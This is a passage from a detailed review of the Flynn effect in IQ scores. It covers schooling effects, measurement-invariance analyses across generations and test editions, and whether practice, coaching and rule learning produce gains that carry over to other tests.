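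Twin studies seem to leave little room for large environmental effects, since identical twins who grow up apart still have similar IQs as adults. Jensen calculated that if environment and IQ correlate at only about 0.33, improving someone's environment by one standard deviation raises IQ by a third of a standard deviation, or five points. The Dutch gain of 20 points would then need an improvement of four standard deviations, so the average environment of one generation would have to be worse than 99.99 per cent of environments in the next.

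Flynn and William Dickens replied that twin studies count effects as genetic even when environments help to produce them. A boy who is slightly taller and quicker than average enjoys basketball, practises more and gets a good coach. His identical twin in another city probably does the same, so twin studies count the effect of the coaching as genetic too. Across generations, people also respond to one another's improvement. When television made basketball popular, more people took it up, the average player improved, and others had to improve to keep up. Dickens and Flynn call this the social multiplier, and they argue that rising expectations about education and work had a similar effect on reasoning. Their model shows that a modest change in environment could produce a large gain, but it doesn't show how much of the actual gain arose this way.

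The evidence about schooling is more direct. In *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?*, Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob (2018) pooled 142 estimates from 42 datasets with more than 600,000 people. Simply comparing people with more and less schooling would exaggerate its effect, because brighter children tend to stay at school longer. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob therefore included only studies with one of three designs meant to avoid this problem.

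| Design | Gain per extra year of schooling, in IQ points |
|---|---|
| Compare people with different amounts of schooling who had equal scores when younger | 1.2 |
| Compare people before and after a change in the law kept pupils at school longer | 2.1 |
| Compare children just either side of the birthday cut-off for starting school | 5.2 |

The designs measure somewhat different things. The cut-off studies test children while they are still at school, so their higher figure may include gains that fade. Changes in the law mostly affect pupils who would otherwise have left early. Still, all three show a benefit, and Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found one in every broad category of ability they examined and at ages across the lifespan.

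The average American adult in 1900 had about seven years of schooling. If each extra year adds about 1.2 to 5.2 IQ points, six more years would add between 7 and 31 points. Full-scale scores worldwide rose by roughly 28 points over a century, so schooling could explain a large part of the rise, though each extra year may not add the same amount. In 1999 Flynn doubted that schooling was the cause, because the subtests closest to school subjects had gained least. According to Bruce Bower's review of *Are We Getting Smarter?*, Flynn credited formal schooling and more complex cultures in that book. The two positions are compatible if schools changed how children reason more than what they know.

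Schooling could raise scores through g or through separate skills. In *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability, or in Specific Skills?* (2015), Ritchie, Timothy Bates and Ian Deary studied 1,091 Scots who had taken an intelligence test at age 11 and took ten varied tests at about 70. After allowing for scores at 11, they compared three models. In the first, schooling raised g, which in turn raised scores on every test in proportion to the test's g loading. In the second, schooling also raised scores on some tests directly. The third model, in which schooling affected scores only directly and not through g, fitted best.

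That supports the sceptics' claim that such gains are not gains in g. But it also supports Flynn, because an advantage that people still have half a century after leaving school is unlikely to consist of test-taking tricks. The study covers one group born in 1936, and people with more schooling also went on to have different jobs and lives, so schooling may not have caused the whole difference.

### What should have changed outside the tests

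If the American gain of almost 18 points had been general, children should have learned more at school and coped better with daily life. The National Assessment of Educational Progress tests large representative samples of American pupils. From 1971 to 2002, reading scores in the fourth and eighth grades rose by the equivalent of almost four IQ points, but almost none of that gain remained by the twelfth grade. In mathematics, the younger pupils gained almost seven points between 1973 and 2000, while twelfth graders gained nothing.

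Flynn explained this using the subtests. Children learned the mechanics of reading earlier, but their vocabulary and general knowledge hardly grew, so at 17 they were no better prepared for adult books than their parents had been. In mathematics, they learned to calculate sooner but did not get better at deciding which calculation a problem needs. This explanation is reasonable, but the twelfth-grade results leave out pupils who have left school. If weaker pupils became more likely to stay in school over the years, the average would understate the real improvement.

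As evidence from daily life, Flynn cites the Vineland Adaptive Behavior Scale, which measures practical and social competence. Researchers compared children aged 7 to 18 with a sample from 1984 and found no gains in communication or social skills. Scores for daily living skills had fallen, although some items, such as sewing or hemming clothes, were out of date. These results count against a large general gain. A smaller gain might not have shown up, since most children can already do many of the everyday tasks on the scale.

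Results from tests of reasoning based on Piaget's work are mixed. In France, small samples suggest that the share of 14-year-olds at the formal stage rose from 35 per cent in 1967 to 55 per cent in 1996, as Flynn's account predicts. But British schoolchildren's performance on tasks about volume and heaviness fell by 0.8 standard deviations between 1975 and 2003. In a later retrospective, quoted by the economics blog Conversable Economist (2019), Flynn allowed that large losses in formal reasoning may accompany gains at the concrete level. This fits his view that skills change independently, but weakens the claim that modern life steadily improves abstract reasoning.

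There is little evidence about adults. Flynn mentions one comparison of Congressional debates on women's rights, in which recent speakers showed more respect for logic and relevance than those of 1918. He notes that this does not mean presidents' speeches to the public have improved. Bratsberg and Rogeberg point out that people with higher IQ scores tend to earn more and live longer than others of their generation. However, a whole generation that scores higher will not necessarily have the same advantages.

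Some critics took the lack of a general improvement to mean that the gains were hollow. In *Shattering Intelligence*, his 2007 essay for Cato Unbound, Flynn replied that nobody reasons this way about other traits. Good people tend to be more tolerant and more generous than average. If white Americans became more tolerant of other races but gave no more to charity, no black American would dismiss the change for that reason.

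The example shows that a gain can matter without following a general factor, but it does not refute Gottfredson, who accepted that narrower abilities might have risen while g stayed the same. Tolerance is also valuable in itself, whereas skill at matrix puzzles matters mainly if people can use the same reasoning elsewhere. Flynn believed they do, particularly in the growing number of professional and technical jobs that require decisions without set rules, but he offered little direct evidence that workers had become better at such decisions. He conceded that the gains were uneven and that people had not become more intelligent in every respect, but denied that this made the gains meaningless. The schooling studies make lasting improvements in particular skills plausible, though much less is known about how useful those skills are outside the tests.

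## Whether intelligence tests measure the same thing in different generations

Flynn and the sceptics both compared the gains on different subtests to argue about what had improved, but neither could tell how much of the gain on a particular subtest came from ability and how much from something peculiar to that subtest. Psychologists can estimate this by fitting the factor model to two generations at once and checking whether the same loadings and intercepts suit both, a condition called measurement invariance. When it doesn't hold, the part of the model that fails gives some idea of what else changed.

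### The four checks

The factor model predicts how strongly the subtests vary together in each generation and the average score on each subtest. Two subtests vary together because both depend on the same ability. Their covariance, the unstandardised form of their correlation, equals the product of their loadings multiplied by the variance of the ability. Researchers first let almost all of the loadings, intercepts and variances differ between generations. They then force one set after another to be equal, checking each time whether the model still reproduces the observed scores about as well.

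Deciding what counts as "about as well" takes some judgement. In a sample of many thousands, a significance test will reject a model over a trivial misfit, while in one of a few dozen it may miss a serious misfit. Many researchers therefore also use the comparative fit index, on which 1 is a perfect fit, and accept the stricter model if the index falls by no more than 0.01.

Researchers first check whether the pattern of factors, meaning which subtests go with which abilities, is the same in both generations. Suppose one generation works out number series by reasoning, while the next has memorized the common series at school. The subtest would correlate with reasoning tests in the first generation and with knowledge tests in the second. If the pattern differs in this way, the subtest measures different abilities in the two generations, and researchers cannot use it to compare them on either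 ability.

Researchers next check the loadings, or how many points on a subtest each point of ability is worth. Suppose a subtest's loading was three in 1950 but only one in 2000, and a person of average ability scored 10 in both years. Someone two points above average in ability would have scored 16 in 1950 and 12 in 2000. Someone two points below average would have scored 4 in 1950 and 8 in 2000. Able people would seem to have declined and less able people to have improved, although each comparison is between people of the same ability. No single figure for the change in average ability could be right, because the scores from the two years are in different units.

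After comparing the loadings, researchers can compare the residual variances, which measure how much people of equal ability still differ on a subtest. If only half of the younger generation grew up with puzzle books, differences in familiarity will make the scores of equally able young people vary more, and the residual variance of the puzzle subtest will rise. Unequal residual variances don't bias the comparison of averages, so some researchers leave this check until last or omit it. But unequal variances do suggest that something outside the model's factors now affects scores more, or less, than it did.

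The intercepts must also be compared across generations. If everyone in the younger generation had grown up with puzzle books, familiarity with puzzles would not create differences among them. The factor pattern, loadings and residual variances could all stay the same, and the change would show only in the average score on the puzzle subtest. Comparing intercepts is a demanding check because changes in a few factors must account for the changes on every subtest. In a battery of 11 subtests with one factor, a single rise in ability must account for all 11 gains, each in proportion to the subtest's loading.

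*Assessing the Flynn Effect in the Wechsler Scales* (Beaujean and Sheng, 2014) compares the problem to measuring temperatures in two places with different thermometers. The Fahrenheit and Rankine scales have degrees of the same size but different zero points, like a subtest whose intercept has shifted. Kelvin and Rankine have the same zero point but degrees of different sizes, like a subtest with unequal loadings. In either case, subtracting one reading from the other does not give the difference in temperature.

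When only a few intercepts differ (partial invariance), researchers can let those vary and use the remaining subtests to compare the generations. Beaujean and Sheng note that scholars have not agreed on how many subtests must remain. Some accept just one, while others want a majority.

The procedure cannot distinguish a rise in ability from another influence that raises each subtest score in proportion to the subtest's loading. If familiarity with tests had this effect, the model would show a rise in ability and no intercept shift.

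### Dutch adults and Danish draftees

Wicherts and colleagues applied these checks to five datasets. Three were their own, from the Netherlands: adults who took the WAIS in 1967 or 1999, people who took the Differential Aptitude Test in 1984 or 1995, and children who took a Dutch intelligence test called the RAKIT in 1982 or 1993. They also reanalysed scores from the Estonian schoolchildren and from young Danish men tested for military service. They concluded that measurement invariance between generations was untenable. In some subtests, though not all, they found uniform bias, or an intercept shift, which means that the expected scores of people of equal ability differed between the two generations by the same amount at every level of ability.

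The Dutch adults made the largest gains. Between 1967–68 and 1998–99, their average scores rose by 0.51 to 1.48 standard deviations depending on the subtest, or about 8 to 22 points on an IQ-type scale. Wicherts and colleagues fitted a model with three factors, each an ability narrower than g. The model fitted both generations with equal loadings but not with equal intercepts. When they let the intercepts of two verbal subtests, Similarities and Comprehension, differ between generations, all three factors still showed gains. The younger adults therefore seem to have improved in three fairly broad abilities and also changed in ways specific to those two subtests.

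The later sample had only 77 people. Chance alone could move the average of a sample that small by about 0.2 standard deviations in either direction, so the gains are well established but their exact sizes are uncertain. With so few people, loadings could also differ noticeably without the model failing, which makes the result for loadings less conclusive than the result for intercepts. The intercepts failed even with this small sample, which suggests that they had moved a long way.

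The Danish data are easier to follow because the battery has only four subtests and one factor is enough. Between 1988 and 1998, Danish draftees' scores on the general factor rose by 0.17. Multiplying that rise by each subtest's loading gives the gain expected on that subtest if nothing else had changed. The loadings in the table are approximate values calculated from the published correlations. They are in test points per unit of the factor, so they can exceed 1. The predicted gains are also approximate, and rounding affects their last digit.

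| Subtest | Loading (approximate) | Predicted gain in points | Observed gain in points | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.0 | 0.17 | 0.19 | +0.02 |
| Second | 1.5 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.00 |
| Third | 1.3 | 0.21 | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| Geometric Figures | 1.0 | 0.17 | 0.51 | +0.34 |

On three subtests, the predicted and observed gains are almost equal. On Geometric Figures, the draftees gained three times as much as the rise in the factor predicts, so about two thirds of that gain is an intercept shift. Some close matches are to be expected, because the factor's rise was estimated from the subtests' own averages, but a single estimate would not necessarily have fitted three different gains this well.

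Invariance fails in these data, yet most of the improvement is consistent with a rise in the general factor. Across the four subtests the draftees gained 1.15 points in total, and the factor predicts 0.81 of them, or about 70 per cent. A researcher who only correlated the loadings with the gains would have missed this. That correlation is roughly −0.4, almost the same as the corrected figure that te Nijenhuis and van der Flier obtained for the Flynn effect as a whole. (Jensen's method would standardise both lists before correlating them, and four subtests are far too few for it in any case.)

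The division between ability and intercept depends on which subtests are assumed to have stayed the same. If only Geometric Figures had kept its old intercept, the factor would have risen by 0.51, and the other three subtests should have gained about 0.51, 0.77 and 0.66 points. They gained much less, so in that case their intercepts must have fallen by roughly 0.3, 0.5 and 0.5 points. This version fits the four averages equally well. Researchers prefer the version in which only one intercept shifted because it is simpler, which is usually sensible, but the scores alone cannot rule out that Danes had become better reasoners and also lost some specific skills that three of the subtests require.

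### When the test itself changes

Much American evidence for the Flynn effect compares different editions of the Wechsler tests. A subtest's intercept, the expected score for people at a given level of ability, can therefore shift because the publisher changed the test, even if people have not changed.

Beaujean and Sheng examined every edition then available: four of the adult scale, four of the children's scale and three of the preschool scale. They had no individual scores, so they estimated the average and standard deviation of raw points on each subtest from the publishers' manuals. Each manual has tables that convert raw points into a scaled score, which in every edition has an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 3. Beaujean and Sheng worked backwards from these tables. For example, if scaled scores of 7, 10 and 13 corresponded to 20, 30 and 42 raw points, the raw average would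 be about 30, and one standard deviation would be 10 points below the average and 12 above it. To get a single standard deviation, they squared the two distances, averaged the squares and took the square root, which in this example gives about 11. These estimates and the correlations printed in the manuals are enough to fit the factor model to each edition and age group.

The analysis used a single factor and allowed loadings and intercepts to differ between editions where they didn't match. The share that could remain equal ranged from about 52 per cent for seven-year-olds on the children's scale to 10 per cent for children aged five or five and a half on the preschool scale. At those two ages, no loadings or intercepts were equal between the second and third preschool editions, so there is no basis for estimating how average ability changed between them.

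Even so, Beaujean and Sheng estimated gains in the factor itself of 0.30 IQ points a year on the adult scale and 0.73 on the children's scale, with an average of 0.44 over all three scales. The adult figure matches the usual estimate of the Flynn effect. The children's figure is more than twice as high and is doubtful. Raw scores rise when a new edition of a subtest has more questions or easier ones. Freeing the intercepts removes some of that distortion, but where few subtests remain unchanged, an error in any one of them has a large effect on the estimate.

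*Using Score Equating and Measurement Invariance to Examine the Flynn Effect* tests whether the WAIS measures the same thing in different generations, using the second, third and fourth editions. It leaves out the first edition because the necessary data did not exist. The researchers began by equating the 11 subtests that the editions share, converting raw scores so that a given score represents the same performance on any edition. They then grouped the publishers' reference samples into 13 age bands and ran the invariance checks on the converted scores.

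Scores were comparable between the third and fourth editions but not between the second and third. The researchers concluded that some evidence pointed to a real increase in intelligence, but that many published estimates rested on an unchecked assumption that scores were comparable. On this evidence, the gain that Winter and colleagues report between the third and fourth editions is more trustworthy than older figures based on the second and third. The results for the third and fourth editions also show that invariance between generations is possible even for a broad battery of subtests.

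### Norwegian conscripts on an unchanged test

Norwegian data avoid changes of edition because the country's armed forces have given the same test to young men every year since 1954. The test has three parts: figure matrices (abstract puzzles like those in Raven's), word similarities and mathematical reasoning. In *Reevaluating the Flynn effect, and the reversal*, Nordmo, Norrøne and Lang-Ree (2025) asked whether the rise and later fall in Norwegian scores came from general ability or from the separate parts of the test.

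They compared groups of conscripts with the same kind of factor analysis that Wicherts and colleagues used. They also fitted multiple-indicators, multiple-causes models, in which time can influence general ability and, separately, can directly influence each part of the test. If men of equal general ability score higher on the matrices in later years, the model will show a direct effect of time on the matrices, which is the same as an intercept shift. These models let researchers follow gradual change without dividing several decades into a few generations.

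Conscripts' scores rose until 1993, mainly because of gains on the matrices, and later fell, mainly because of declines on the word and mathematics tests. Nordmo and colleagues infer that both trends reflect changes in specific skills and in the properties of the tests, not in general ability. They warn researchers against treating the scores as a stable measure over the decades. This warning applies to the many studies that have linked these records to health and other outcomes.

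A test's properties can therefore change even when its wording stays the same. According to a post about *Reevaluating the Flynn effect, and the reversal* on the forum of Riot IQ, a company that sells intelligence tests, the researchers think mathematics scores fell because Norwegian schools moved from calculation by hand towards mathematical concepts. If so, a conscript of 2010 might understand mathematics as well as one of 1990 and still score lower. The post also claims that such findings help to solve Flynn's puzzle of how scores could rise so far without people seeming far cleverer than their parents. They help with the part that concerns general ability, but they cannot show how much a gain in matrix reasoning is worth.

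The evidence against a change in general ability is also less decisive because the Norwegian test has only three parts, and only one of them, matrices, uses abstract puzzles. If Norwegians had improved at every kind of abstract reasoning, their matrices scores would have risen while the other two scores stayed the same. The same pattern would appear if they had only learned to do matrices. Distinguishing between these explanations would require a second, different test of abstract reasoning, which the armed forces never gave.

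*Large-Scale Item-Level Analysis of the Figural Matrices Test* (Helland-Riise, Norrøne and Andersson) analysed answers to individual questions with models that relate the chance of a correct answer to a person's ability. A model with one ability fitted well in every year examined, so the questions do seem to measure a single skill. But at the upper end, the test separates able men from very able ones poorly. As scores rose, more conscripts would have moved into that range, so the records may understate later gains among them.

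### Gains and losses that pass the checks

Two recent studies from German-speaking countries found measurement invariance, one of them during a period of falling scores. In *Measurement-Invariant Fluid Anti-Flynn Effects in Population—Representative German Student Samples (2012–2022)*, Oberleiter, Patzl and colleagues (2024) used a reasoning test that representative samples of German pupils, 19,474 in total, took in 2012, 2018 and 2022 as part of PISA, the international survey of 15-year-olds. Each of the test's 16 problems shows a sequence of three geometric figures, and pupils must pick both of the next two correctly to get credit.

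Here researchers check single problems rather than subtests. They ask whether, in every year, pupils of equal reasoning ability have the same chance of solving each problem and each problem separates able pupils from weaker ones equally well. Requiring both, along with equal residual variances, lowered the comparative fit index from 0.968 to 0.964, a drop well within the usual allowance. Between 2012 and 2022, estimated ability fell by 0.34 standard deviations and raw scores by 0.38, which Oberleiter and colleagues convert to a loss of 4.68 to 5.17 IQ points a decade. The fall is surprising because abstract reasoning showed the largest gains in the twentieth century.

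Most of the decline in estimated ability, 0.25 standard deviations, had happened by 2018, so school closures in the pandemic cannot be the main cause. But pupils took the test on paper in 2012 and on a computer afterwards, so the format changed in the same period as the large drop. Oberleiter and colleagues argue that invariance rules out the change of format as an explanation. Invariance does rule out a format effect that made some problems harder relative to others. However, if working on a screen made pupils a little slower or less careful on every problem, this would probably appear in the model as lower ability. The decline from 2018 to 2022, when the format stayed the same, was less than 0.1 standard deviations. This is the safer estimate of a real loss, though it covers only four years.

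*Inconsistent Flynn effect patterns may be due to a decreasing positive manifold* (2024) compares two representative samples, totalling 1,267 people, who took the same battery in 2005 and 2024. All six subscales were measurement invariant, and scores on each rose by 0.18 to 1.24 standard deviations, or about 3 to 19 IQ points in 19 years. Lower-scoring people gained most. Because the subscales were invariant, these look like real improvements in the abilities each one measures. But the gains differed widely between subscales, and the invariance of each subscale does not show that g rose.

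### Weaker correlations among subtests

The same comparison found that the general factor had weakened. It explained less of the differences between people in 2024 than in 2005, by between 3.7 and 6.6 percentage points depending on how the researchers extracted it. *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g* reports that scores also rose in Austria between 2005 and 2018 while correlations between subtests weakened, meaning that people who did well on one subtest were somewhat less likely than before to do well on the others.

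One explanation is specialisation, in which modern work and education reward people for developing particular abilities, and the correlations among abilities weaken from one generation to the next. *Generational IQ test score changes and the positive manifold of intelligence* illustrates this with a decathlete, whose total score depends on ten events. If the athlete starts to train mainly for the javelin, the total rises at first, but the javelin result becomes a poorer guide to performance in the other nine events. Further javelin training adds less and less distance, the neglected events get worse, and the total eventually falls.

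*Executive function Flynn effects are independent of psychometric g in aging populations* distinguishes two ways that abilities could change unevenly. Broad changes may affect all abilities but to differing degrees, making people's profiles more uneven. Or the environment may have increased the value of some abilities relative to others, for example by demanding more visual reasoning or more use of digital devices. Average scores could rise in either case.

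Correlations can also weaken without specialisation if people become more alike in general ability. Suppose general ability accounts for 49 per cent of the differences on each of two tests, so that the tests correlate at 0.49. If the weakest performers then catch up a little, and the variance of general ability shrinks by a fifth while everything else that affects the scores varies as much as before, general ability accounts for about 43 per cent of the differences on each test and the correlation falls to 0.43. This hypothetical drop of five to six percentage points is within the range that the researchers observed between 2005 and 2024, and the weakest performers in their samples did gain most. A narrower spread of general ability could therefore explain much or perhaps all of the weakening.

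*Inconsistent Flynn effect patterns may be due to a decreasing positive manifold* goes further and treats weaker correlations as a noticeable cause of the recent falls in IQ. This is doubtful, because correlations can weaken while every average rises, as happened in that study. Specialisation would lower average scores only if it took time or effort away from other abilities, as when a decathlete trains for one event and neglects the other nine. No one has yet shown that this happened in the populations whose scores fell.

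*Generational IQ test score changes and the positive manifold of intelligence* examined 204 Austrian Air Force pilots and air traffic controllers, recruited between 1992 and 2016, on up to 12 subtests. Scores rose on most subtests, but the share of differences explained by a single factor did not change systematically. This is only modest evidence against a weakening of the general factor. The air force chose these people partly for their ability, so the group contains few of the weak performers who gained most elsewhere, and the researchers expected less weakening among high scorers. Scores on verbal arithmetic rose by 2.4 IQ points a year up to 2007, which is too fast for a change in the population and more likely reflects who applied or how well they had prepared. The sample is also too small to reveal a change of a few percentage points in the share explained by a single factor.

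Weaker correlations make it harder to tell whether general ability has risen. If a single factor summarises people's scores less well than it used to, a rise or fall in that factor leaves out more of what changed. The effect so far is small. A loss of up to seven percentage points still leaves a substantial general factor, and researchers could still compare generations on that factor if the loadings and intercepts stayed equal.

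The intercepts have mostly not stayed the same across generations. The Dutch, Danish and Norwegian results all include gains specific to certain subtests, and Giangrande and colleagues found the same in the Louisville twins. The German and Austrian studies that found invariance tested whether the questions in a narrow test still measure the same narrow ability, while the studies that found failures mostly tested whether the gains on different subtests fit a few shared abilities. Both sets of results can be right if particular abilities have really changed by different amounts. Among comparisons of broad test batteries, only the one between the third and fourth editions of the WAIS clearly passed, and those editions were published only 11 years apart. A failed check is good evidence that something besides the shared abilities has changed, but in Denmark and the Netherlands those abilities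 appear to have risen as well.

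## Whether coached and practised gains carry over to other tests

So much changed in people's lives between 1950 and 2000 that nobody can say for certain why an intercept shifts between generations. Practice and coaching are easier to study because researchers know what people did between two tests. They can also assign coaching at random, then give everyone a different test to see how far the gain carries over.

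### How much practice and coaching add

Kulik, Bangert-Drowns and Kulik (1984) pooled earlier studies in *Effectiveness of Coaching for Aptitude Tests*. On intelligence tests, practice alone raised scores by 0.25 standard deviations, or about four IQ points. With coaching, the gain was 0.51 standard deviations, or nearly eight points.

Later work also found that practice raises scores. *Retest effects in cognitive ability tests* (Scharfen, Peters and Holling, 2018) combined 174 samples from 122 studies. In this meta-analysis and three earlier ones, estimates of the gain from a first sitting to a second range from 0.23 to 0.42 standard deviations. At the Flynn effect's rate for full-scale IQ, a population would take 12 to 22 years to gain as much. One of the earlier meta-analyses, which Scharfen, Jansen and Holling (2018) summarise, found larger gains when people saw the same questions again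 and when they were coached between sittings.

Retest gains vary considerably from test to test. Pallentin, Rummel and Danner (2026), in *Investigating retest effects in cognitive ability tests*, found that each new sitting added about 10 IQ points, with the largest gains on memory tasks and the smallest on creativity tasks. People who started with high scores improved at the same rate as the others. According to Salthouse and Tucker-Drob (2008), researchers have detected retest gains five and twelve years later, so practice can hide a decline in studies of ageing.

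### What commercial coaching adds to SAT scores

Researchers have studied coaching most closely for the SAT, the American college admissions test that Flynn puzzled over. It traditionally had a verbal and a mathematical section, each scored from 200 to 800 with a standard deviation of about 100. Companies such as Kaplan and The Princeton Review sell short courses that they say raise scores.

In the 1970s the US Federal Trade Commission obtained the enrolment records of coaching companies in the New York area and compared 556 coached students with 1,566 uncoached ones. Briggs (2005), in *Meta-Analysis*, describes how the estimate for one company shrank as analysts improved the comparison. Coached students at first appeared to gain 55 points more than uncoached students on the verbal section of the SAT. But the two groups differed in family background and school record, and allowing for this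 cut the figure to 30. Donald Rock of the Educational Testing Service, which produces the SAT, then looked at students who had taken both a preliminary test and the SAT before they enrolled in a course. Their verbal scores were already rising faster than other students' scores, and allowing for that reduced the estimate to 17 points.

Briggs also lists the results of randomised studies and of newer surveys, including one by Powers and Rock (1999) and his own of 2001.

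| Estimate of the coaching effect | Verbal, in points | Mathematics, in points |
|---|---|---|
| One company, simple comparison | 55 | 40 |
| Same company, allowing for background | 30 | 30 |
| Same company, also allowing for earlier growth | 17 | not estimated |
| Median of randomised studies | 14 | 12 |
| Powers and Rock (1999) | 6 | 18 |
| Briggs (2001) | 11 | 19 |

The better-controlled estimates of the effect of SAT coaching are mostly between 5 and 20 points a section, or at most a fifth of a standard deviation. A coached student is likely to see a larger improvement, because retaking the SAT adds about 14 points on its own, and to credit the course with all of it. Betsy Jane Becker's widely cited 1990 meta-analysis put the average effect at 30 points a section, but it used the unadjusted figure of 55 points for the New York company.

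Longer courses raise scores more, but with sharply diminishing returns. Messick and Jungeblut estimated in a 1981 review that the first 20 hours of coaching add about 20 points in mathematics and 12 or 13 in the verbal section. Doubling those gains would take about 120 hours for mathematics and 250 for the verbal section. A course that long is hard to distinguish from ordinary teaching, and students could well learn a good deal of mathematics or vocabulary from it.

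### Whether a retested score measures the same thing

If people remember particular questions or methods, their second score may depend less on reasoning than their first did. Researchers can check this with the invariance tests they also use to compare generations, but the results of two studies from the same decade seem to conflict.

Reeve and Lam (2005), in *The psychometric paradox of practice effects due to retesting*, reported measurement invariance and stable estimates of ability even though observed scores changed. By the equation for average scores, a group's average cannot rise if its ability and all the intercepts stay the same. These findings can therefore all hold only if some intercepts shifted while the loadings stayed equal, or if the gains came through abilities narrower than the stable one. In either case, a test can rank people much as before while the average rises for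 reasons other than general ability.

Lievens, Reeve and Heggestad (2007), in *An examination of psychometric bias due to retesting on cognitive ability tests*, studied 941 candidates who took a high-stakes cognitive test. They compared candidates' first and second attempts, and also compared second-time with first-time candidates tested on the same occasion. They found no measurement bias at the first attempt. At the second, the factor behind the scores was less closely tied to g and more closely to memory, and the scores no longer predicted later performance.

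Reeve worked on both studies, so the difference between their results is not a dispute between rival schools. Incentives may explain some of it. Candidates who need a higher score have good reason to memorise types of question and their solutions, and those with the best memories will gain most from doing so. People with less at stake may just become more comfortable with the test. Whatever the explanation, retesting damages a test in some cases but not in others.

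Other evidence suggests that the loss of predictive power in the 2007 study is unusual. Over nearly a century of research, second scores have tended to predict academic and job performance slightly better than first scores. The result also depends on the type of test. Lievens, Buyse and Sackett (2005), in *Retest Effects in Operational Selection Settings*, found that candidates gained half a standard deviation when they retook a cognitive test. On a knowledge test, the second score predicted performance better than the first. This is probably because someone who fails a knowledge test can learn the subject before retaking it, and the second score includes what they learned.

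### Whether coached scores still predict performance

A randomised experiment in Israel tested coaching more directly. In *The Effect of Coaching on the Predictive Validity of Scholastic Aptitude Tests*, Allalouf and Ben Shakhar recruited 366 students preparing for the country's university entrance test, which resembles the SAT. They randomly assigned three quarters of them to a course of about 40 hours and gave all the students two versions of the test six weeks apart. The course taught one type of question at a time. For verbal analogies, for example, students learned to recognise about ten relations between two words, such as one thing being part of another.

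Coached students gained about a quarter of a standard deviation more than uncoached students on the verbal and mathematical sections. The two groups' gains did not differ significantly on the English section, which the course did not cover, so there is no sign that the course made students better test-takers in general.

Allalouf and Ben Shakhar then compared test scores with marks in the national school-leaving examinations, where most questions require a written answer rather than multiple choice. The correlation rose by 0.06 between the first and second tests for coached students and by 0.05 for uncoached students. They concluded that coaching had not made the test worse at predicting performance, and took this as evidence that students had learned more than irrelevant tricks.

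The conclusion about prediction is sound, at least for large effects, but it is little evidence of whether the gain was real. If a course added 25 points to everyone's score without improving their ability, no correlation would change, so the test would predict just as well as before.

A better check is to compare coached and uncoached students who have the same test score. If the coached students' extra points are empty, they should do worse in the school examinations. Allalouf and Ben Shakhar found a slight difference in that direction, but it was not statistically significant, and their study was too small to settle the matter. Given the correlations they found, coached students whose 25-point gain was entirely empty would average only about one mark lower in the examinations than uncoached students with the same score. With complete results for only 207 coached and 67 uncoached students,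 chance could easily produce or hide a difference that small. Students had also taken some of the school examinations before the course began.

Allalouf and Ben Shakhar describe an older study, by J. E. Marron in 1965, in which the gains were large enough to show the effect. Students on long preparatory courses for American military academies and selective colleges gained about three quarters of a standard deviation. Those from the courses with the largest gains later did less well at college than their scores predicted, so some of their extra points had not come from anything that helped them in their studies.

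Brief coaching can also make a test better at distinguishing between people. In the 1970s Y. Bashi gave Raven's Progressive Matrices to 4,559 Arab pupils in Israel who had never seen the test, coached them for about an hour and tested them again. Their scores rose by between half and three quarters of a standard deviation, or 8 to 11 IQ points, and the new scores predicted their school results slightly better than the first ones. If some children have met such puzzles before and others haven't, the first scores partly reflect that difference, and an hour of instruction removes much of it. So the coached scores could measure reasoning better than the uncoached ones, even though the pupils' reasoning had not improved by as much as their scores.

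### Learning the rules of a test

Pupils can gain so much on Raven's in an hour partly because its puzzles share a small number of rules. In one kind of puzzle, every row contains the same three shapes in a different order. In 1990 the psychologists Patricia Carpenter, Marcel Just and Peter Shell showed that five rules, alone or in combination, could solve the test's problems. A person must work out which rules apply and keep track of partial results while applying them. In later experiments, people tried rules they had already used, and found the right one faster as they gained experience with the test.

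Armstrong and Woodley argue that learning a test's rules explains both retest gains and the Flynn effect. Discovering the rules of an unfamiliar puzzle depends heavily on general ability (g), while choosing among rules already known depends more on memory and habit. As people learn the rules, their scores rise and the test becomes a poorer measure of g. On this account, schools, puzzle books and games have given whole populations something like the experience of a retest. Gains should be largest on tests that reuse a few rules and smallest on tests of knowledge, which have no rules to learn.

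To test the idea, they sorted 14 tests into four levels by how much each depends on rules, and compared the levels with the size of the Flynn effect on each test. The averages in the table come from the gains they list.

| Level | How the test uses rules | Example | Number of tests | Average gain in IQ points per decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IV | A few rules solve most problems, and the problems are grouped by rule | Raven's Standard Progressive Matrices | 1 | 5.7 |
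| III | Some rules recur, but people must find new ones along the way | Cattell Culture Fair | 3 | 3.9 |
| II | Many rules, which are more like general strategies | Block Design | 6 | 2.5 |
| I | People rely on knowledge or on unstructured problem-solving | Draw-a-Man | 4 | 2.1 |

The correlation between level and gain was 0.60, which is statistically significant for 14 tests. Armstrong and Woodley acknowledge that they assigned the levels themselves, that their ratings were subjective, and that other raters should repeat them. The result also depends heavily on Raven's, which appears twice, in standard and modified forms. Without those two entries, the correlation falls to about 0.26, far too low to be significant with 12 tests. The large gains on Raven's were part of what the theory set out to explain, so they cannot also count as strong evidence for it.

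The theory makes testable predictions. Practice on Raven's should make scores depend less on mental speed, which Armstrong and Woodley regard as the core of g, and more on working memory and the unconscious learning of patterns. The shift from g towards memory among the 941 candidates fits this fairly well, although they took a different test. The theory also predicts that gains from extra schooling should be largest on the tests that depend most on rules.

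Some results fit this explanation less well. Pallentin and colleagues found the largest retest gains on memory tasks, which give people little to work out, though people may have learned better ways of memorising. The 18-point generational gain on the Coding subtest is also hard to explain, because Armstrong and Woodley place Coding at the lowest level.

Arendasy and Sommer (2017), in *Reducing the effect size of the retest effect*, offer more direct support for the idea that people learn while they take a test. Their invariance analyses fitted that explanation. Scores also rose much less at a second sitting when the first had used an adaptive test, in which a computer chooses each question based on the person's answers so far. An ordinary test often starts with easy questions that teach the method for the hard ones, and an adaptive test gives people fewer chances to learn this way.

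How far such learning should carry over depends on what people learned. Armstrong and Woodley distinguish exposure to particular rules from greater sensitivity to rules in general. A child who has learned the five rules of Raven's should do better on other matrix puzzles that use them, but not on number series or verbal analogies. Getting better at looking for rules should help with all of these, and perhaps with school subjects such as algebra. Armstrong and Woodley think both kinds of learning contributed to the Flynn effect, but say it is unknown whether exposure adds anything beyond sensitivity. Researchers cannot tell from scores on a single test which kind occurred.

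### Training working memory

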